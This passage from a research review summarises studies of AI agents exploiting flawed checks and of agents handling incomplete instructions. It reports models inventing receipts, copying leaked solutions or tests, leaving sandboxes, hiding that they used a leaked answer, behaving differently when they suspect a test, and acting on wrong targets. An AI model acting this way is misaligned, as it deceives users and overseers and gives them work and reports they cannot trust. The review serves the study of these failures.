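Neither study measures whether checking is harder than producing. The Qwen team shows that particular verifiers fail when an agent trains against them, which could happen even if a person could check any single answer in a minute. Its monitor shows that a check can recover much of what the tests lose if it covers how the agent worked as well as the final code. Motwani and colleagues tested more directly the older assumption that checking is easier than producing. They had a small model write several stories, compare them and pick the best. A much stronger model usually preferred that pick to a story chosen without comparison, so even a small model can judge fiction better than it writes it.

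But those stories had not been shaped by training against the judge. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion, performance on that criterion kept rising, while the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Plesner and colleagues planned about 100 steps per run. Steps in the two studies may differ in size, and medical criteria are less subjective than literary ones, so the cheap judges might have stayed reliable for much longer. Testing this would require training well past 100 steps and having doctors, not other models, grade the answers.

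## Tests of whether agents exploit flawed tasks

Someone who buys a finished model usually knows little about its training, but she can still test whether it exploits a faulty check. She gives it a task whose check it can pass without doing what she meant, runs the task many times, and counts how often the model passes that way. Suppose Nora asks an agent to enter ten receipts in her accounts, but one of the files is empty. A program checks only that there are ten entries in the right format. The agent fails if it enters nine receipts and reports the empty file, but passes if it invents a tenth. If it invents a receipt in 30 of 100 runs, its exploitation rate is 30%.

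An honest agent can't pass this check, so the test measures what an agent does when it must either fail or pretend. If the tenth receipt were only hard to read, the agent could also pass by trying harder, and it would probably pretend less often. The same model's rate of pretending can therefore differ greatly between two tests.

### Eight settings

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings. They class the first five in the table as non-coding and the other three as coding.

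| Setting | Task | What counts as exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help customers, then give each one a link for rating the service | Leaving out the link more often for an angry customer than for a friendly one |
| Email assistant | Mark each email for the user to read or ignore | Hiding a colleague's recommendation of a new email assistant more often than one of a new assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program |
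| Sales | Record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter | Reaching the quota, which is impossible with valid sales alone |
| Multiple choice, known score | Answer an exam question | Choosing a wrong answer after learning that it will score highest |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between two actions | Choosing the misaligned action because it earns more |
| Data entry | Complete several tasks, one of which has an empty description | Inventing an answer to the empty one without reporting the gap |
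| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Write code that passes a set of tests, one of which is wrong | Passing every test, including the wrong one |

The email setting includes the comparison with Slack because an assistant might hide any recommendation as clutter. If it hides the Slack message in 20% of runs and the message about its own replacement in 35%, its rate is the difference, 15%. A negative difference counts as zero, so chance can produce a small positive rate but never a negative one. A large difference shows that the assistant treats its own replacement differently, but it doesn't show why.

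Every leading model in the study exploited the check at least occasionally in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. All the models tested, which also included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, are now old, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model today. The study's comparisons of training methods and instructions are more likely to remain useful.

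Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of open models, each a model before and after *reasoning training*. This is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems, often in mathematics and programming, after writing out its reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited the checks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned to imitate other models' reasoning. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, so a starting rate of 10% would become about 40% and 14%, respectively.

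The Qwen team observed that coding agents can pick up shortcuts during training, which may explain part of the difference. But some earlier models made too little progress in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, to exploit anything, so part of the rise may reflect greater ability. The study's results can't show how much.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison exploited the checks more often at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models exploited the checks at least as often when they did not reason at all.

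The researchers also tried two remedies. In the three coding settings, where no honest solution could pass, they told the models that they could give up or skip the impossible part. This sharply reduced exploitation by the OpenAI and xAI models, but the other models' rates stayed the same or rose slightly. This remedy worked best in data entry, where Grok's rate fell to 7% and every other model's to below 3%. The other remedy was to forbid the specific exploit, which a developer can do only if she already knows about it. This lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploitation almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell only a little in programming.

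### Planted exploits

To count exploits, researchers usually have people read the records of each run, which is slow, or have a language model do it, which is less reliable. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided both by planting exploits in the tasks. They gave models text games such as Wordle, along with a small file system. Depending on the game, the file system contained the solution, code with a bug, or files that let a player read or change the opponent's instructions. A program recorded each time a model used one of these.

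Twelve models used an exploit in 17.2% of runs on average, with three games per run. The averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but rates also differed widely between exploits. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited a bug in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 opened the solution file in 10% of runs and read its opponent's instructions in 60%.

Models generally exploited the games more when the games were harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Forbidding exploits made them less common but did not stop them. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini exploited the games less when told this. When a model played ten Wordle games in a row and could remember the earlier ones, it almost always used the hidden solution again after using it once. An assistant that remembers its past work could form a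 similar habit, but Wordle is weak evidence about how assistants behave in office work.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 practical computing tasks. They gave each task a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and recorded whether the agent opened those files. Five models attempted every task once under each of five sets of instructions.

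| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

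Roth and colleagues consider the second column of figures the most realistic, because a developer can always ask an agent not to cheat but can't describe a flaw she hasn't found. This general request roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose, and in one run it reasoned about whether the warning covered the reference solution and concluded that copying it was valid problem-solving. Even a precise prohibition left room for interpretation. GLM-5.2, told not to read the folder's contents, considered whether it was still allowed to run the files.

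The program detects only the planted exploits, so the true rates could be higher. The rates also depend heavily on the kind of exploit, so a buyer who wants to know whether a model "cheats" has to consider which kinds it will encounter. In another experiment by Roth and colleagues, four of the models could pass only by satisfying tests that contradicted the instructions, and they did so in 78% to 100% of tasks. In a third experiment, none of the four exploited more than 2% of tasks. Of these models, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but was the least likely to satisfy the contradictory tests.

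### Rates for newer models

Developers publish some exploitation rates in their system cards for new models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 37.5% of a set of impossible programming tasks, or 20.0% when told not to, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited 45.0%, or 37.5% when told not to. On impossible tasks in graphical interfaces, the same kind of instruction backfired, as a warning had with Gemini, and raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24.0% to 31.6%.

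In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model exploited flaws at a rate of about 15% on new computer-use tests, which the company had written after finding that some training tasks rewarded shortcuts. Cheating earned a reward in only about 0.06% of the model's training episodes on a large group of coding tasks, although the model attempted it in roughly 20% of episodes on the tasks it shared with other recent models. The 15% and 0.06% figures are not directly comparable, because the computer-use tests were built around known weaknesses and the 0.06% counts only attempts that succeeded in training.

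Anthropic tested its next model, Mythos 5.2, in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an area meant to isolate a program from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Because these figures come from the same test, they are better evidence of a change than a comparison between different cards.

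In an outside test of 25 scenarios, the security company Gray Swan also found low rates of exploitation for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the task in 0.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Other companies' current models exploited tasks far more often. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also supplies Anthropic with a testing tool, but says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions.

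Gray Swan argues that the rate of exploitation should be very close to zero because agents meet flawed tasks many times a day. At 0.8%, an agent that met 50 a day would exploit about one every two and a half days, and Nora would have to find it among 125 pieces of work.

### When the repair already exists

Tests can also have flaws that nobody put there on purpose. Cursor, a company that sells coding tools, examined 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, tried to fix bugs from public software projects in a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published in July 2026, Cursor's Naman Jain reports that in 63% of its successful runs, the model retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. A second model judged each run by reading it, without being given the pass or fail result. The agent usually found the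 accepted fix on the web, and sometimes in the project's stored history.

Jain then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 14 passes per 100 tasks. Before the change, 63% of its passes, or about 55 per 100 tasks, had used a retrieved repair. If the model still solved the tasks it had previously solved unaided, it also solved about 41 of those 55 without the published repair, so it could have worked out most of the answers it copied.

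The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and the GPT models generally lost less than the newest Claude models. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost the most on this benchmark, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. This result reflects poorly on Cursor, but the audit supports the company's preference for tests built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. Jain adds that the gap's size depends on the prompt, and that agents tried more shortcuts when told to keep working without stopping.

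Whether looking up the repair is cheating depends on what the task is for. The developer of the online shop would welcome a published repair for the double discount, since other people have probably reviewed and used it, and an agent that spent an hour inventing its own would be a worse engineer. But if she is choosing between two agents to repair bugs that nobody has fixed, she learns almost nothing from a copied repair about which to choose. Jain similarly argues that open access may be part of the task when a test measures how well agents use a project's surroundings, but that it spoils a test of whether they can solve the bug.

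In both cases she would want to know where the repair came from. If she were testing the model, she could discard the run. If she were the shop's developer, she could check that the repair suits her version and that its licence allows her to use it. Anthropic tests for this kind of disclosure by leaving the answer to a coding task somewhere in the project and checking whether the model mentions using it. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time, though the card doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all runs or only of those in which the model found the answer. Failing to tell the user is more worrying than using the answer, because she then can't judge whether using it served her purpose.

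### Who decides what the task meant

An exploitation rate depends on what the test's designer decides the model should have done. Roth and colleagues say that a note inside the planted folder marked it as off limits, but the note they reproduce only explains that the folder holds reference solutions and tests for validating the tasks. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to start again without them. The program counted this as an exploit, as it would have counted silent copying, though some users would have been content with the report. The rates under an explicit prohibition are much harder to dispute, and they are also the lowest for most of the models.

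Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may contain ambiguities they missed, but they argue that in most settings at least one model had a low rate of exploitation, which suggests that a model can tell what they wanted. This is reasonable evidence, but a model may also have a low rate because it never noticed the opportunity. In the airline test, the disputed route around the rules became known only when stronger models found it.

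A task's author can also fail to notice that its check leaves out most of the task. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) examined IFBench, a benchmark that adds conditions to ordinary requests, such as including exactly five numbers in the answer. A program checks only the added condition. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked a question with no added condition, it gave a full answer that three AI judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. With the five-number condition, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which earned full credit from the program but 2.00 from the judges. Models that met more of the conditions also tended to give worse answers. Anyone looking only at IFBench's scores would mistake such replies for good instruction following and would not count them as exploits.

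### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its exploitation rate in tests will understate its rate in ordinary use. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the older models they studied very rarely mentioned being tested, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Both also have some of the lowest exploitation rates.

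Anthropic also looks for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong author cheema quotes the Mythos 5.2 card, in which this awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of the transcripts from a broad behavioural audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card includes little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might think nothing is real and take a risk it would otherwise avoid.

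A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it exploits a flawed task. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task with a planted shortcut, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate at which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task. The added sentence may also have acted as a hint to behave well, much like the general warnings in other tests, so the result does not show how often the model suspects a test without being told.

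peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a task from an existing benchmark whose flaws nobody had planted, and the model exploited them. From this and other runs, peralice judged that it takes advantage of weak checks about as often as Opus 5.5, although it falls for planted traps much less. If so, the low rates on planted exploits may partly reflect skill at recognising a trap, and a user's own badly written check would not look like one.

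A model can also avoid the exploit and still do less of the work. Goodhart Labs, which builds tests of this kind, asked Fable 5.2 to solve difficult sums in its head. In some runs, the tool for entering answers also worked as a calculator. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動* reports that the model hardly ever used it to calculate. But the model stopped within three minutes in 12 of the 17 runs where the tool could calculate, compared with 6 of the 19 where it could not. Goodhart Labs thinks the model was saving effort rather than hiding its ability. The samples are small, but a test that only counted exploits would classify nearly all of these runs as honest, including those in which the model gave up on sums it might have solved.

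## Tests of whether agents infer what the user left unsaid

An agent that ignores every planted shortcut can still do the wrong job if its instructions left something out. To test for this, researchers usually remove some of the instructions from a fully specified task and check whether the agent makes up for the gap. How it can do so depends on who, if anyone, has the missing information.

### Three gaps in what a user says

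The user may know something and not say it. Suppose the developer of the online shop has decided that the discount never applies to gift cards, but neither her request nor the code mentions this, so the agent has to ask. Most benchmarks of incomplete instructions test this kind of case, often with a language model that plays the user and is given all the requirements. For example, in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the simulated user starts with an incomplete request and reveals the rest while reviewing the agent's plan and code.

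The user may also leave out a fact because she doesn't know it, even though it can be found in the project's files. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". But the request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a plain retry would charge the customer twice. Asking the owner doesn't help, because she thinks the payment failed, so the agent has to read the logs. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called TiGanEval to test agents on cases like this. Of the 13 earlier benchmarks they compare it with, only SWE-Touch combines a mistaken user with a project that contains the truth.

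Sometimes even the user doesn't know what she wants until somebody tries the work. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asks for an essay with a unique tone but can't say which tone. She finds out only after rejecting one draft as too emotional and another as too distant. The agent can't find the answer in a file or by asking her, so it has to show her something. Kim and colleagues test this situation with simulated users whose wishes become more specific during the conversation. Dai and colleagues also test it, using vague opening requests.

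### The payment that had already gone through

Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of requirements. The *stated requirements* are those the owner gives, in this case to try the payment again. The *true requirements* are everything the finished work must satisfy, including that the shop charges each order exactly once. The *inferred requirements* are the agent's current estimate of the true ones, which starts with the instruction and can improve as the agent reads files and runs experiments. If a £54 order times out, an agent that follows only the stated requirements charges another £54, while one that has read the logs checks whether the money has arrived before retrying.

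TiGanEval has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five true requirements, which a program checks. The agent receives a short instruction that covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in half and two in the rest. Human reviewers made sure that an agent could work out every missing requirement from the project, and that no file stated it outright. When a submission fails, a simulated user describes only what a person would notice, such as a customer charged twice. The agent can then try again, up to a total of four submissions.

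Each model worked under three conditions. In the *full* condition, it received the complete specification. In the *partial* condition, it received the short instruction and was told to treat it as evidence and to investigate the project. In the *literal* condition, it received the same short instruction and was told to treat it as complete. The table gives the share of tasks in which the work met all five requirements, for five of the 12 models.

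| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, up to four submissions | Full, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |

Eight of the models completed most of the tasks with the full specification. With the short instruction, their success rates on the first submission fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. The other four, all smaller models, rarely succeeded under any condition. The study includes neither GPT-6 nor any Claude model, so the newest models may do better. An agent that met four requirements out of five counted as failing. The share of individual requirements met fell less, by 23 to 43 points.

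Agents that treated the instruction as evidence met 16 to 34 points more of the requirements on their first submission than agents in the literal condition. Adding a similar line to an ordinary prompt probably wouldn't produce as large a gain, because the literal condition tells the agent to infer nothing, which is not how agents normally work.

Liu and colleagues also had three models write a plan before starting, and none completed more tasks this way. GPT-5.6 Luna completed two tasks with or without a plan, while Kimi K3 fell from 14 to 11 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 16 to 14. These drops could be due to chance. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

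The researchers examined 100 failed attempts from the partial condition to find out what went wrong. In 72 of them, the agent had mishandled the evidence.

| What the agent did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25 |
| Ran a check whose output showed the violation, but never fixed it | 21 |
| Repaired only the case that the user had reported | 11 |
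| Followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| Never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter | 5 |

In another 24 attempts the agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call endlessly, and in four it damaged something that had worked. A missed requirement does not always mean the agent failed to infer it. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, points out that an agent may recognise an unstated requirement and skip it. Rewards based on tests give no credit for behaviour that no test covers, and many agents have instructions to keep their changes small.

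The simulated user's complaints mainly helped agents fix the problems she had reported. The eight stronger models fixed 37% to 59% of reported violations in their next submission, but met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before she mentioned them. Research tasks were harder than software tasks. In a software task, an agent can discover a double charge by replaying an old order, but in a research task, an experiment without a proper control still runs without errors, so the agent has to learn from the records that it needs one.

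The shop owner never meant to charge anyone twice, so an agent that prevents double charges does what she intended and corrects only her mistaken belief about the payments. She would probably still want to know that it built something other than a plain retry, but TiGanEval scores only the delivered work, so telling her doesn't raise the agent's score.

### Acting on the wrong thing

A bad first submission in TiGanEval costs nobody any money. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied work in which a wrong guess can do immediate damage. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, covers 69 kinds of task from the running of software projects and live services, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a server. Each is based on a documented incident, security flaw or feature of a tool. For each task, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and then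 made it vaguer or more alarming along three axes:

- *intent clarity*, or how plainly the instruction states the action (four levels)
- *target certainty*, which runs from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects (four levels)
- *blast radius*, or whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system (two levels)

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts. Only the wording changes, while the environment and the correct action stay the same. The agents worked without asking for confirmation, and a program compared the state of the system before and after.

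Ji and colleagues tested three models in five combinations of model and *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools. Across the combinations, the agent touched the wrong target or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. These were 27% to 46% of all runs, including those in which the agent asked or stopped.

Vagueness about the target hurt performance the most. When the instruction named the target uniquely, the agent did exactly what the user intended and no more in 67.9% of the runs where it acted. With the vaguest references, that share fell to 8.6%. An agent that knew which object the user meant could still work out a loosely worded action, but when several objects fitted the description, it could act only by guessing.

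The agents acted almost as often when the wording suggested that damage could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it suggested that damage would stay contained (65.5%). In the calculation about Nora's newsletters, by contrast, a more harmful mistake was a good reason to ask. The test may understate the agents' caution, because an agent that inspected its environment would have found the same files and services whichever wording it received. The models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4) are also small or old by current standards.

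The harness affected how often an agent asked the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked one in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex tool, but in only 10.5% in the open-source harness OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions. If so, a developer can get the same model to ask more questions without retraining it.

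### Asking before building

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks based on Upwork freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and questions a simulated client who knows all the requirements. Once it decides it has enough information, it builds the software without further contact. A separate copy of the agent, given the same information, answers questions about what the client wants, so the researchers can tell whether the agent misunderstood the client or failed to build what it had understood.

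GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every acceptance test in 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 60%. With 100 tasks, these differences are within the margin of error. Li and colleagues then varied what two cheaper models could learn from the client. The table shows how often these models' software passed.

| Model | No questions | Questions before building | Questions while building | All requirements given at the start |
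|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Asking questions first recovered between half and two-thirds of the loss caused by the missing information. It did not recover more partly because the agents stopped asking too soon. Across the nine models, agents had on average fully drawn out only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they started to build. They also misdescribed 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

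More surprisingly, asking questions during the work led to much worse results than asking them beforehand. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up their early assumptions with the client's later answers. Agents that could ask throughout also understood the requirements less well at the end, which supports this explanation. It is unknown whether the strongest models have the same trouble.

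An agent can't always ask everything in advance, because some gaps in a request appear only once the work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks with three to five such gaps each. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how short a stop has to be. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

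The four models in that study solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. None solved more than 10% of the software tasks when they had to ask. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, so these figures measure how agents perform when questions are essential and don't show how often ordinary work requires them. The researchers also trained a smaller model with a reward for well-chosen questions. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over between databases and software.

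The best time to ask may depend on what is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that on long tasks, an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while an answer about the input data stays useful until about halfway. Answers that came later than that left the agent worse off than if it had never asked. An agent could therefore clarify the goal before it builds anything and still ask about a strange input file when it opens one.

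### Too many questions or wrong guesses

An agent that asks about everything will find every gap in the user's instructions, but answering it can take the user as much work as doing the task. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents on *precision* P, the share of questions that concern a real gap, and *recall* R, the share of gaps that the questions resolve. They combine the two as 2PR/(P + R). If an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps, but only four questions concern real gaps and each resolves a different one, P is 8%, R is 80% and the score is 14.5%.

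That formula leaves out the harm a wrong guess would do. The results from UnderspecBench allow a rough comparison that includes it. DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked, did the job properly in 36.8% of runs and overstepped in 46.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5, in Anthropic's Claude Code, asked in 44.5% of runs, did the job properly in 21.4% and overstepped in 27.0%. Suppose a proper job is worth 1, overstepping is worth −c, and every other outcome is worth 0. DeepSeek then averages 0.368 − 0.463c and Haiku 0.214 − 0.270c. Haiku is ahead when c is more than about 0.8, but both averages are then negative, so the user would be better off running neither unless answering Haiku's questions adds enough value to raise its average above zero. When c is close to 0, as with a draft that Nora will read before sending, guessing is better.

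Many of the questions that agents ask are also badly chosen. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of people. On its information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% of these concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated. Some of the questions about stated requirements may have been reasonable requests for confirmation, but they still took up the user's time.

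One remedy is to drop any question whose answer could not change what the agent does. *CONTRA* (2026) applies this to code by generating programs under different possible answers and comparing how they behave. If the shop's discount works the same way under either answer, the question can be dropped. With at most five questions per task, this method balanced missed and needless questions better than three other methods for all four coding agents tested.

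*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) also counts the user's effort, penalizing a question more if it is hard to deal with or the agent could have avoided it. Waiting for an answer also takes time, but an agent with several jobs can ask Nora a question and work on something else in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies when having other work makes it better to ask at once than to keep searching.

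### When the user has no answer yet

Even well-chosen questions can fail if the user hasn't formed a view. Kim and colleagues represent a person's wishes as a tree, in which "includes an animal" may lead to "includes a pet" and then to "includes a cat". Their simulated user can mention only wishes she has already discovered. She discovers the next one when the assistant asks about it specifically or shows her something that fits, and coming close helps a little. The assistant earns a point for each wish it helps her discover and loses up to one point if its reply is too long.

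Simply telling a model to help users find out what they wanted had mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B asked questions the simulated users couldn't answer, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options instead, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Training on the new reward improved discovery by around 10% over the best alternatives and shortened conversations by about a third. In a study with 75 people doing writing tasks, users of the trained model were more satisfied and finished sooner.

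Kim and colleagues assume that users already have their wishes in outline and never abandon one after discovering it. They acknowledge that real users may construct their wishes during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. For example, if Nora sees three brochure layouts, her favourite will probably be one of the three. The model avoids Wei Dai's worry about an agent that changes its user only because of its assumptions about users' wishes.

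Some wishes come up only when the user has a working product to look at. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) had agents build 50 websites from short requests. After each version, a program tested the site in a browser, and a language model rewrote the failures as a user's complaints. With GPT-5.4, the share of checks passed, weighted by difficulty, rose from 56.6% in the first round to 90.1% in the third, and 52% of the sites met every requirement. But the researchers wrote the full list of requirements before the agent started, so the benchmark measures how well an agent fixes faults that someone points out, not whether it can handle wishes that nobody foresaw.

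### Learning from edits to email drafts

An email assistant can also learn without asking, from the corrections people make to its drafts. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method for doing this with a language model. Suppose the assistant drafts a message to one of Nora's friends, and she shortens it and deletes "Kind regards". The model writes a note that would explain her changes, such as "informal, short, no closing", and stores it with the message. Before the next draft, it looks up the notes on the most similar earlier messages, merges them and follows the result. Nora can read the notes and correct them.

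The researchers tested the method on 200 emails, with GPT-4 acting as the user. GPT-4 had a different preferred style for each of four kinds of email, and the assistant had to infer these preferences. The researchers counted the tokens GPT-4 inserted, deleted or replaced when editing the assistant's drafts. Learning the preferences cut the total by 73%, from about 31,100 to 8,400. When the assistant was given the true preferences, the total was 1,850. On document summaries, learning cut the total by only 31%, and learning a single style for all of them was worse than learning nothing.

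An assistant could need fewer edits without understanding the user better. The version that needed the fewest edits to its emails matched its notes to the right kind of email only 36% of the time, when guessing would have scored 25%. Another version scored 49% but needed more edits. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) found a similarly weak link between good notes and good writing in this test, and attributed this to the test's measures, editing procedure and invented preferences. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues had also checked their results with a few people, but only on summaries.

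An edit is ambiguous evidence of what the user wants. If Nora corrects a date and leaves a clumsy paragraph because she has a train to catch, the edited letter is better than the draft but still a poor model to copy. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) therefore distinguishes between imitating the edited text and learning only that the user preferred it to the draft. The 2024 method treats a draft she hardly changes as confirmation of its notes, although she may have been in a hurry.

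Later work has involved more real users. One study tested *PersonaMail* (2026), an assistant that reuses the corrections people made to earlier emails. When participants reused settings from earlier emails, they spent 4 minutes 18 seconds describing what they wanted, 58.5% less than on their first email and 28.7% less than with an ordinary assistant. Part of the saving came from practice.

Watching what people do can also reveal preferences that they would misreport if asked. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people judged which of 16 email-writing situations they would want help with. They said that urgency mattered most, but their choices depended least on urgency and most on the effort of writing. Nora might tell her assistant to draft the urgent replies and then find that she would rather have had help with the long ones.

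### What a simulated user can stand in for

Language models played the user in most of these tests, and they behave differently from people in ways that affect the results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of these simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, complained less when things went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably than the people did.

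*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the user simulator can also change an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Agents did worse on hard tasks with simulated users than with people in four countries, and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

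Simulators also make mistakes about the task. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one that gave its phone number before the agent had asked for it, so the agent no longer had to find out what it needed. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated user's answers contradicted the task, and agents that received such an answer scored about half as well as the others. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by having a second model check the client's replies. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, just over half of which were wrong.

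The results about acting without asking depend least on the simulator. UnderspecBench measures changes to a system and has nobody to answer questions. In TiGanEval, the loss of 53 to 67 points arises on the first submission, when the agent has a fixed instruction and hears from the user only if it asks her something. The results about questions depend much more on the simulator. A simulator that volunteers information makes an agent look better at asking than it is. The one that Trinh and colleagues used makes an agent look worse, because it replies "irrelevant question" to any question that doesn't address missing information. If the agent asked Nora slightly the wrong thing, she would often tell it what it should have asked.

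## Records of agents working for real users

Unlike a simulated user, whose goals are set by a script, a real user has her own purpose, and she may change her mind, miss a fault or give up. When she corrects an agent, she also reveals something about what she meant by her first request. Test suites can't provide this evidence because their designers decide in advance what counts as a good result. Session logs can, because they store what a user typed and what the agent did, but they don't include correct results to compare the agent's work against.

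### Finding misunderstandings in a log

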